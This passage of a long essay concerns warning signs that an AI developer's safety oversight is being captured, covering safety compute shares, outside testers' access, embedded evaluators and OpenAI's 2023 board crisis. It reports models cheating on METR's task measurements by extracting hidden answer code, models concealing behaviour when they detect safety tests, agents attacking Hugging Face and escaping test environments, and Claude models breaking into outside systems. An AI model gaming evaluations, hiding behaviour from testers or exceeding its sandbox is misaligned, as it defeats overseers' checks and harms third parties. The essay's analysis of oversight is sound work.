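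Meanwhile, everyone else's compute has grown from 80 units to 460, nearly sixfold. If the work the teams have to check has grown at the same rate, each piece now gets about a third as much checking as before. The head of safety would then be right that safety research is falling behind, even though the chief executive can truthfully say it has never had more resources.

| Question | Best measure | How it misleads |
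|---|---|---|
| Can the team do more research than last year? | Absolute compute | It rises at almost any fast-growing company |
| Is oversight keeping up with development? | Safety compute compared with compute for capability research | Relabelling a project can change it overnight |
| Is somebody holding this team back? | Approval rate and waiting time for extra compute, compared with other teams | A shortage can slow everybody down |
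| Are there enough people to investigate and object? | Headcount, excluding staff who also build products | AI agents now do much of the research |
| Do the team's findings change anything? | Launches delayed at its request, and who can overrule it | Good early work leaves less to delay |

The third question is the most useful for detecting capture. If an oversight team has 70 percent of its requests refused and product teams have 65 percent refused, the refusals are weak evidence of a campaign against the oversight team. If product teams have only 20 percent refused, someone should explain the difference. Waiting time also matters because a slow approval can amount to a refusal. If a safety team needs chips to test a model that ships in four weeks and gets them in six, it can't test the model before release.

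One way to measure an oversight team's authority is to check what happens to a launch if the team does nothing. If the launch goes ahead by default, the team has to persuade an executive to stop it every time it objects. If the launch needs the team's signature, an executive has to overrule the team to proceed, which usually leaves a record. A company can drop the signature requirement without cutting the team's budget.

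Money matters mostly because it buys things such as salaries that can compete with those of capability teams and contracts with outside testers. Researchers who studied banks found that pay can also show how much standing someone has.

### What weak risk departments did to banks

Banks had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, because their risk managers were supposed to restrain traders and lenders who brought in the profits. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied 74 of the largest listed American bank holding companies in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, a 2010 working paper that the Journal of Finance later published in revised form. Their index scored each bank on several features:

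- whether it had a chief risk officer, and whether she was an executive officer
- whether she was among the five best-paid executives, and how her pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the directors on the risk committee had relevant experience, and how often they met

Banks that scored higher on risk management in 2006 held fewer of the riskier mortgage securities, had a smaller proportion of bad loans and carried less downside risk in 2007 and 2008. These differences held after the researchers allowed for size, profitability and fixed differences between banks. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found in a 2012 study that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board also did better during the crisis than those where the officer reported to the chief executive.

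A cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid bad mortgages, in which case the appointment didn't cause the lower losses. The researchers tried to rule this out, but data on one crisis and a few dozen banks can't settle the question. The cause matters less for an early-warning sign, because a weak risk department would be a useful signal even if it were only a symptom. A larger problem is that the study measured rank, pay and access to directors, not the department's budget. It therefore supports tracking a safety team's authority more than tracking its compute.

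The British bank HBOS illustrates what the index is meant to measure. Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk, said he had warned the bank it was growing too fast. HBOS dismissed him in 2004, and he later told Parliament that the executive who took charge of risk had never worked as a risk manager. Lloyds TSB agreed to take over the failing bank in 2008. HBOS denied it had dismissed Moore for his warnings, and the accounting firm KPMG, which it had hired to investigate, didn't uphold his allegations. But a parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the risk department had too little status and expertise to restrain the lending divisions. An outsider could have checked the new risk chief's background four years before the collapse.

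Parts of the index would work for an AI developer. American listed companies generally have to publish the pay of their chief executive, finance chief and three other best-paid executives. Anthropic's future filings should show whether anyone in charge of safety is among the five, although a salary isn't informative if the person is a co-founder with billions of dollars in shares. OpenAI is still private, so outsiders don't have even this figure.

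### What developers publish

Readers can't normally work out from a developer's safety publications how much compute a safety team asked for or got. System cards report the tests on a particular model, risk reports argue that its dangers are acceptable, and roadmaps set out planned work. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has experts grade the companies in its AI Safety Index, but a grade summarises many practices, so it can stay the same while a team's resources fall.

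In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the closest thing to a budget so far. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. For research carried out by AI itself, the safety share was 12 percent.

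Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports the company's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on compute. Both points are fair, but Anthropic chose the week and the definitions, and a single week can't show a trend.

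*OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring would add about 20 percent to its compute costs. This most recent figure is easy to confuse with the 2023 pledge of the same percentage, but it covers monitoring of the company's own systems, not alignment research. More monitoring is welcome, but a safety team could still have its experiments refused.

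Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of a full disclosure that shows how much the definitions matter. In their invented company, research that makes models more capable takes 64 percent of all compute, other research takes 4 percent, and safeguard classifiers (programs that check for misuse) take another 4 percent. The rest mostly serves customers or sits idle. The same company could advertise any of these figures for safety:

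| What it counts as safety | Out of what | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Other research | All compute | 4% |
| Other research | All research compute | 6% |
| Other research and classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Other research and classifiers | Research and classifiers | 11% |

Dean and Larsen propose that a company log every job that runs on its chips, along with who started it and how long it ran. The company would then sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had labelled non-capability work. A third-party auditor would check the results. Dean and Larsen want the company to put the numbers in documents that carry legal liability, partly because a chief executive and board who could be liable for a false figure would make sure they knew the true one. That would also help directors from whom management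 had withheld information.

According to the proposal for verifying a slowdown, a company could cheat by mislabelling capability research or by using compute outside the log, but additional measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6 percent. That may be accurate enough to verify a slowdown. But if the 6 percent refers to total compute, the error would be larger than the entire compute budget for non-capability research in the proposal's example. An auditor who wanted to know whether a safety team had lost a quarter of its chips would need a narrower check, such as that team's own allocation records.

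No developer is known to publish a figure for safety resources that outsiders can audit. Anthropic plans to let embedded evaluators monitor its measurements, which would be an improvement if the evaluators can see the underlying logs as well as the totals.

### When agents do the safety research

Headcount used to be an acceptable substitute for these numbers, because outsiders could estimate it from professional profiles and published papers. It is becoming less useful as AI does more of the work. Soni reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Ten safety researchers with enough compute to run a thousand agents might find more problems than a hundred without it, so a safety team could shrink and still become more effective.

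An oversight team could also keep all its staff and become nearly useless because its compute was cut. Dissolving a team of 30 people produces resignations, news stories and perhaps a letter to the board, but an executive can halve the compute for the team's AI agents by changing a number in a budget. The agents won't report the cut to a journalist, and although the staff might, they could have trouble proving that it was unreasonable at a company where everybody wants more chips.

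An oversight team's authority still depends partly on its people. A director can call a safety researcher and ask what worries her, and a researcher can refuse to sign a report. So it makes sense to count the people who can object separately from the compute used for research. If agents take over most of a team's experiments, the number of people who read the results and can take them to the board matters more than the team's total size.

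### An early sign that few people can see

If Kahn's sources are right, the Superalignment team's problems with compute got worse about six months before OpenAI dissolved it. Anyone with access to the quarterly budgets could have followed the decline. The public learned the details only after the team was gone, so outsiders had no early warning.

A fall in an oversight team's share of compute is weak evidence of capture, because competition pushes every developer to spend more on capability and customers. A fall in the total amount the team receives is less common at a growing company and harder to explain by competition alone. Ranking these signs is a matter of judgement, but the strongest would be that the team's requests suddenly start to fail while other teams' requests still succeed, soon after the team opposed a launch or its leader fell out with the chief executive.

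Outsiders can use public data to estimate how much compute safety work receives. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of how much compute the largest developers use, whether they own or rent it. Multiplying an estimate of a developer's research compute by the published share that goes to safety gives a rough absolute figure. If Anthropic's research compute doubled before its next report, for example, safety's share could fall from 6 percent to 3 percent without any cut in the compute safety work receives. A share below 3 percent would be a reason to ask why.

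Directors are in a much better position to measure this. A board's safety committee could ask each quarter how much compute the oversight teams requested, how much they received and how long they waited, along with the same figures for other teams. If the company budgets as OpenAI did in 2023, it already has these numbers, so refusing to provide them would itself be a bad sign.

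## Track how much outside testers are allowed to see

Outside evaluators depend on a developer even more than its own safety staff do, because the developer decides whether they see a model at all. But evaluators usually publish the terms they worked under, whereas compute budgets stay secret. Outsiders can therefore tell when access changed and compare companies.

### Eight parts of access

A company can truthfully say that independent experts tested its model even if they had only a few days with an unfinished version. Scoring access in eight parts makes such claims easier to compare. Each part gets 0 for the narrowest access in the table, 2 for the widest and 1 for anything in between.

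| Part | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Time before release | A few days | A month or more |
| Model version | An early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) | The final version and earlier checkpoints |
| Safeguards | On | A second copy with them off |
| Reasoning | Hidden or summarised | Everything the model writes while it works |
| Models used inside the company | None | The most capable one that staff use |
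| Publication | The company approves the report | The tester publishes and can dispute redactions |
| Payment | The company pays, and has other business with the tester | Somebody else pays |
| Ending the arrangement | The company can end it without anyone knowing | The tester can announce that it ended and why |

Keeping the scores separate is better than adding them up, because a high score for time could hide a zero for publication. Evaluators have been working on similar criteria. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, a standard on evaluators' independence, access and transparency.

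METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June (METR 2026), scores very unevenly. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a copy without safeguards and the model's raw reasoning, and METR takes no payment for this work. But the evaluation covered only one model, and publication scores 0 because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR changed no conclusions after their review. OpenAI could still legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

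The same evaluation illustrates why testers need to see more than a model's scores. METR was estimating the length of the tasks that the model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The model often cheated, once by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. METR considered neither number robust, but a tester who saw only passes and failures would have got the larger one without knowing that cheating had raised it.

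### What narrowed in 2025

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months in 2023. One GPT-4 tester said some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The same month, METR wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time, using only simple software to turn the model into an agent.

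Safety reports also came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, saying the first release was experimental. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July without a safety report and published one in August.

OpenAI responded to criticism of its testing times by saying that automation had made its evaluations more efficient. That is plausible for scripted tests, but less so for experts looking for weaknesses that nobody has thought of yet. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI also said that outside testers had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. Testers who follow a model through development may need less time at the end, so the number of days before release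 can exaggerate how much scrutiny has been lost.

The change in publication terms is harder to explain away. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 before publication, which METR said wasn't true of any other report on its website. The same condition applied to its report on GPT-5.6 Sol ten months later. Lucas Sato of METR listed what OpenAI's review had removed, apparently from the GPT-5 report: details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. He said the cuts didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone.

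Other kinds of access widened in the same year. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, the two companies tested each other's public models and relaxed some safeguards for the tests. That October, METR published a review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic had shown METR internal documents, answered its written questions and let it interview key employees.

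Outside testers also had limited access before 2025. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes METR's predecessor, ARC Evals, on its test of GPT-4. ARC still needed to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning (extra training to bring out hidden abilities) before it could judge the model reliably. In a 2024 comment on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a member of the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio wrote that the group would like to test models before release, but that each laboratory decided whether to allow this.

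Counting evaluations would miss most of these changes in access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists one model evaluation done in partnership with developers in 2023, three in 2024 and six in 2025, so the number doubled in the year when testing times reportedly fell sharply. It lists only two for 2026, although METR had far more access to the companies that year than before.

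### What testers saw in 2026

Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and gave it non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, none of the companies could veto the public report, though each could redact its own confidential information.

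Each company could also leave the exercise without public notice, so outsiders can't tell whether a company missing from the report refused, left halfway or was never invited. METR says it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

Government institutes have tested models before release too. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that the American institute's 2024 agreements promised access to major new models before and after release. *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the UK's institute, Apollo Research and METR all found signs that GPT-5.6 reasoned about its safety tests and concealed its behaviour. METR's own report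 also describes substantial awareness of the test environment. If a model behaves differently when it notices a test, another month of similar tests may add little, so testers also need to see how it behaves when staff use it for ordinary work.

#### Six days at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face was a chance to track how much outside testers could see. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI let the three researchers examine about 1,300 transcripts, with raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Greenblatt works for the nonprofit Redwood Research and exchanged Signal messages with OpenAI staff that later featured in the October dismissals.

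OpenAI allowed the investigators on its premises for two days at the end of July and for two more two-day visits in August. They had taken "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. They also received a more complete set of transcripts only then. Even six days was short, since The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

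OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier incidents in training. It also excluded its own inquiry and its plans for fixing the problem. The investigators could explain in detail what the agents did, but not how well OpenAI's managers handled the warnings, which matters more for detecting capture. OpenAI let them publish only 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company contained over 100.

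The testers took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. They also admit they worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this worry affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. A company therefore has some influence over a report even if it never asks for a change, because it can withhold the next invitation.

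### The embedded evaluators promised in September

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company with employee-like access, and Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters report, says Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control" and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations said that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

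Anthropic's talks had moved on by 8 October, according to one of those people. A week later it announced its terms with METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. This comes close to the pledge, and publication scores 2.

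Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review.

OpenAI's version, announced in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November, is narrower:

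| Arrangement | What the testers examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, like Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run, less than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly undermine their developers' controls | OpenAI approves the staff Apollo can talk to |
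| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publishing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research has the most detailed terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI and may publicly explain the limits of their work. Under the publication terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

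Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would make it hard for an employee to warn outsiders about an executive. None of the testers can read Slack, where employees discuss their work. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. The testers could therefore discover that a model is deceptive without noticing that the chief executive had exempted himself from the rules on using it.

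OpenAI told NPR, the American public radio network, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that testers can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Caution about access isn't always a pretext, because outsiders are another way for secrets to escape. METR has disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys earlier in 2026, though the key was for public models and METR believes no sensitive information leaked. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each tester and has a say in who joins some of the teams. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

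#### Who pays, and who can walk away

Nonprofit testers such as METR raise their own money. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work of Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded testers should not have other significant commercial dealings with the lab they assess. A tester with a large contract elsewhere in the company could lose that contract, as well as the testing fee, over an unwelcome finding.

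Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund. This would separate a tester's income from any single company, but each company would still control testers' access. A developer could also buy its tester. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

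### When Anthropic halted outside cyber tests

Access can also fall sharply for a good reason. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment, Anthropic searched its own records. Kelly's *Anthropic Audited 141,006 Eval Runs* describes three incidents in which Claude models reached the internet from an outside tester's environment and broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had reduced the models' cyber safeguards for these tests. It later found a fourth incident, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

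Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations that summer. In the eight-part table, its scores for these tests would have dropped to zero at once, just as if a leader had halted them to hide a dangerous model. Until Anthropic gave its reasons, a tester who had lost access would have been right to record a warning sign.

Several facts then made capture a poor explanation:

- People outside Anthropic could contradict its reason if it was false, because the models had broken into other organisations' systems.
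- Anthropic also paused its own higher-risk training environments for several weeks, which would not help a leader who only wanted to escape scrutiny.
- The halt covered cyber tests, not all outside work. METR published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.
- METR was soon investigating the incidents themselves, according to Tom's Guide.

On 31 August, Anthropic published new security rules for testers. The rules set terms on which testing can continue, which suggests a temporary halt. Within seven weeks, METR had broader access than before. Still, Anthropic wrote the rules itself and could make them too strict for a small nonprofit to meet. Observers can check for this by seeing whether outside groups again report cyber results on the next major models, and whether those groups include testers who have criticised the company.

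When outside testers' access falls, observers should log the date, ask the company for a reason and an end date, and judge the fall once the end date passes. If the company gives neither, the warning sign should stay on the record.

### Models that only the company uses

Tests before release miss what a company does with a model before deciding to release it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to keep more of their best systems inside, because a model that automates AI research helps its owner pull further ahead. Selling access to it would give away part of that advantage.

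The attack on Hugging Face involved such a model. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and what OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model". METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol less than two weeks before the start of the test that led to the attack. Outsiders had good access to that one model shortly before its release, but they learned little from it about what a large group of agents, some of them running on another model, would do inside the company.

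A long period of internal use can also make the published testing time misleading. Suppose staff start using a model on 1 March, testers receive it on 18 August and the company releases it on 1 September. The company can accurately advertise two weeks of independent testing, although staff used the model for five and a half months before any outsider saw it. The number of days between the first internal use and the first outside test is a more useful measure. If a company cancels a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders may never test the model.

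This gap gives a faction time to use an advantage that nobody else knows about. Stix and colleagues warn that rapid AI progress inside a company could let it accumulate power undetected. The same secrecy could help one executive gain power over the rest of the company. If only 20 people can use the best model, directors might not know what it can do for the executive who chooses them. Outside testers could tell the directors, provided the testers get access at the same time as staff.

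Stix and colleagues recommend that developers write a system card before they use a highly capable model internally, and share the card with selected staff and government agencies. They also propose a dedicated board to oversee internal use, with rules on who may use the model and for what. Publishing only the date of first internal use would let outsiders measure the time between internal use and public release, without revealing how the model works.

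METR partly remedied this in early 2026 by looking at whole companies instead of waiting for releases, and it tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year. If a company from the first exercise is missing from the second report, METR may be unable to explain why, because companies have the right to leave silently. Journalists and directors should therefore ask the company directly.

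### How much a fall in access is worth

Outside testing is one of the few signals that observers can compare between developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a variety of outside testers, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh overall. Neither result is much evidence about capture. OpenAI's ranking came out in July, the same month its agents attacked Hugging Face, and xAI was already under Musk's control when it fell.

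Release pressure probably causes most reductions in testers' access. In spring 2025, OpenAI and Google faced complaints about rushed tests or late reports within weeks of each other, which suggests competition more than a takeover at either company. A shorter test before a single release is therefore only slightly more likely during a takeover than otherwise. This is a judgement, since nobody has measured it.

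A fall in access is more informative if rivals are widening access at the same time, or if it follows an unfavourable report. The kind of access lost also matters, because a rush to release explains why testers get fewer days, but not why they lose the right to interview staff or to say what the company redacted. Trade secrets may explain those restrictions, so an observer should ask whether a narrower rule would have protected them. It would also be a strong sign if the chief executive took over decisions about testers' access from safety staff.

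The September pledges also show roughly how early this warning can come, since insiders could see the promise being weakened some six weeks before the public could read the terms. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed on 1 October, says that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, even though Altman had already promised them access like an employee's. Reuters reported on the negotiations about two weeks later, and OpenAI announced the terms on 16 November.

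OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, which will be easy to check when they end. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, which the two organisations intend to follow with about eight weeks of broader access in early 2027. Apollo's four-month agreement should end around March. If the next agreements cover more models and let testers speak to staff without OpenAI's approval, OpenAI probably limited access at first out of caution. If OpenAI drops the testers who reported the most serious problems and renews the others, release pressure will be a much less plausible explanation.

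## Work out which signals come before open defiance

A refused request for chips, a shorter testing period and a director's sudden resignation may all be signs of the same takeover, but they are unlikely to appear at the same time. An observer who knew their usual order could estimate how much longer the checks on power would last. There are too few AGI developers to learn that order from, but political scientists have compared dozens of democracies that have lost their checks since 1900.

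### The order in which democracies lose their checks

The political scientists Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, examined 69 completed episodes between 1900 and 2021 in which a democracy became substantially less democratic. Democracy broke down in 62 of them and survived in 7. The data come from V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg whose country experts rate political institutions. The researchers sorted 31 of V-Dem's indicators into three groups:

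- Horizontal accountability covers checks by other state institutions, such as legislatures and courts.
- Diagonal accountability covers the media and civil society.
- Vertical accountability covers elections and political parties.

At an AI developer, directors and trustees most closely resemble the courts and legislature, while outside testers and outspoken staff most closely resemble the media and civil society.

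The researchers then compared every pair of indicators. For example, V-Dem scores both the legislature's oversight of the executive and the government's compliance with the high court from 0 to 4. If compliance scores higher than oversight in more than half of the recorded situations, the researchers infer that oversight fell earlier. An indicator's final score is the number of indicators that outlasted it minus the number it outlasted, so checks that tend to fall first have the highest scores. Consecutive years with no change count only once, so that slow declines don't outweigh quick ones.

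On average, horizontal checks fell first, then diagonal ones, then elections. The researchers had expected the media and civil society to go first. The scores for a few indicators show where open defiance of courts fits in:

| Indicator | Democracy broke down | Democracy survived | Before 1994 | Since 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of the executive | 23 | 9 | 24 | 20 |
| Legislature investigates in practice | 20 | 10 | 17 | 20 |
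| High court independence | 14 | 13 | 5 | 18 |
| Compliance with the high court | 6 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Free and fair elections | −11 | 3 | −17 | −6 |

In the countries where democracy broke down, leaders tended to escape oversight and investigation well before they stopped obeying the high court. Since 1994, high courts have also tended to lose their independence long before governments stopped complying with them, whereas before 1994 there was almost no gap between the two. This suggests that recent leaders have preferred to change the judges rather than ignore their rulings.

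#### How often the order fails

The order is an average, and the study doesn't count how many countries followed it from start to finish. For any pair of indicators, the researchers say the reverse order rarely appears in more than 20 percent of the recorded situations, but ties are common. In the countries where democracy survived, oversight and compliance have the same score, although seven cases are too few to say much about survival.

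The method also infers the timing of changes from levels, so a country whose legislature was always weak would appear to have lost oversight early, even if nothing had changed. Six of the 69 episodes are German wartime occupations, such as those of Norway and the Netherlands in 1940, which provide no evidence about how an elected leader chooses a first target.

*How Autocratization Unfolds* (2025), a revised version covering 63 episodes up to 2022, found the same order. It also found that the order was much the same whether or not democracy survived, so an observer can't predict the outcome from the order alone.

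*The would-be autocrats' toolkit* (van Lit and van Ham, 2025) cites two studies that, unlike the one by Sato and colleagues, found that leaders attacked civil society and the media before the courts and legislature. All three studies agree mainly that elections are not the first target. Van Lit and van Ham also catalogued more than 400 actions that elected leaders have used to weaken democracy since 1990 and sorted them into seven types, ranging from covert and ambiguous to overt. They think leaders choose among these types according to circumstances.

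*Effective Strategies to Resist Democratic Backsliding* (2025), a paper from Harvard's Ash Center, adds that a leader who fails to control the legislature may turn to a crackdown or a referendum instead. So an observer who has seen one attempt fail should look harder at the other checks, because the leader may target those next.

#### When leaders defy courts openly

Leaders usually obey judges because defiance hurts them politically. In *Trump's Judicial Defiance Is New to the Autocrat Playbook, Experts Say* (2025), the Harvard political scientist Steven Levitsky says that leaders extremely rarely simply claim the power to override court orders. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey and Viktor Orbán in Hungary spent years replacing judges or forcing them to retire, and Levitsky says that they and Hugo Chávez hid what they were doing.

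The article is about an exception, the second Trump administration, which scholars accused of ignoring a court order on deportations within two months of taking office. The administration's defenders say judges have too much power over the executive. Fortune (2026) later reported violations of lower-court rulings in 31 lawsuits, although officials eventually backed down in about a third of the cases. Legal scholars and former judges could recall at most a few violations in the full terms of other recent administrations.

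If these scholars are right, open defiance can come early when a leader believes the check is already too weak to punish it. Levitsky attributes this partly to the congressional majority's cooperation with the president.

There is also a stage between quiet erosion and open refusal, which Protect Democracy's *The Trump administration's conflict with the courts, explained* calls "legalistic noncompliance", or using legal language and procedure to mask defiance. The group campaigns against the administration, but the category is useful apart from that dispute. A company can do something similar by accepting a safety committee's decision in principle while finding a reason why it doesn't apply to a particular release.

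The signals may not appear in the same order in a company as in a state, because a board can dismiss a chief executive overnight. The executive can also win by persuading staff and investors to leave with him, a tactic with no close equivalent in a state.

### OpenAI in 2022 and 2023

The closest case in AI is the failed dismissal of Sam Altman from OpenAI. Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and now runs a rival, sued it in 2024, accusing it of betraying its charitable mission. Former executives and directors testified under oath at the 2026 trial, so it is possible to compare what insiders knew with what outsiders could see.

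The earliest document is a memo that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, wrote to Altman in September 2022. A Reuters report carried by TimesLIVE quotes her complaint about "constant panic around our projects", which she said caused chaos and churn. According to the memo's title, only Altman had access to it. The quoted passages are about poor management, and a reader at the time would have had little reason to see them as evidence of a takeover.

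Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports testimony from Shivon Zilis, then a director, that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so she is hardly neutral. But her account fits that of Helen Toner, who has said that the board learned of the release from Twitter.

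Murati also described an attempt to skip a safety review. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal safety board, which reviewed models before release. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer at the time, found that his account didn't match Altman's, and made sure the model went through the review. If her account is right, the model was reviewed only because she checked Altman's claim with someone else.

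In October 2023, Helen Toner, an OpenAI director, co-wrote a paper that compared the company's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. News reports later said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, complained to her about it and then sought other directors' support for removing her. Some also said that he misrepresented one director's view in the process. An attempt to remove an independent director soon after she has criticised the company is one of the more specific warning signs an observer could have, although directors may lawfully ask a colleague to leave and a chief executive may reasonably object when a director criticises the company in print.

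By then, the directors were also hearing from executives. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had collected examples of what he saw as Altman's failings for more than a year. In a 2023 memo to the board, he described a "consistent pattern of lying" and said that Altman pitted executives against one another (Fortune, 2026). Toner testified that Murati and Sutskever supplied the documents behind the board's decision to remove Altman (Field, 2026). So the most important evidence came from two unhappy executives rather than from regular reports to the board.

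The board voted to remove Altman on 16 November and announced the next day that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Murati became interim chief executive, and Emmett Shear soon replaced her. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, according to Antena 3's *Dezvăluiri din interiorul OpenAI în procesul lui Elon Musk cu Sam Altman*. Sutskever also signed, and later said he did so to keep the company from being destroyed. Altman returned within a week. Toner, Tasha McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

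| Date | Event | What outsiders could see then |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Murati's memo to Altman | Nothing |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT comes out, by two directors' accounts without notice to the board | The release, but not the missing notice |
| Before November 2023 | Murati's dispute with Altman over a safety review | Nothing |
| October 2023 | Altman reportedly seeks Toner's removal | Toner's paper, but not the dispute |
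| Autumn 2023 | Sutskever's memo reaches directors | Nothing |
| 17 November 2023 | The board announces Altman's dismissal | The decision and a brief reason |
| 20 November 2023 | Staff publish their letter | The letter and most of its signatures |
| 21–22 November 2023 | Altman returns and most directors change | The outcome |

Insiders had a written complaint roughly 14 months before the dismissal, and directors knew of the missing notice for almost a year. Outsiders learned of the conflict on the day the board acted, and the board lost within five days.

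#### Altman's side

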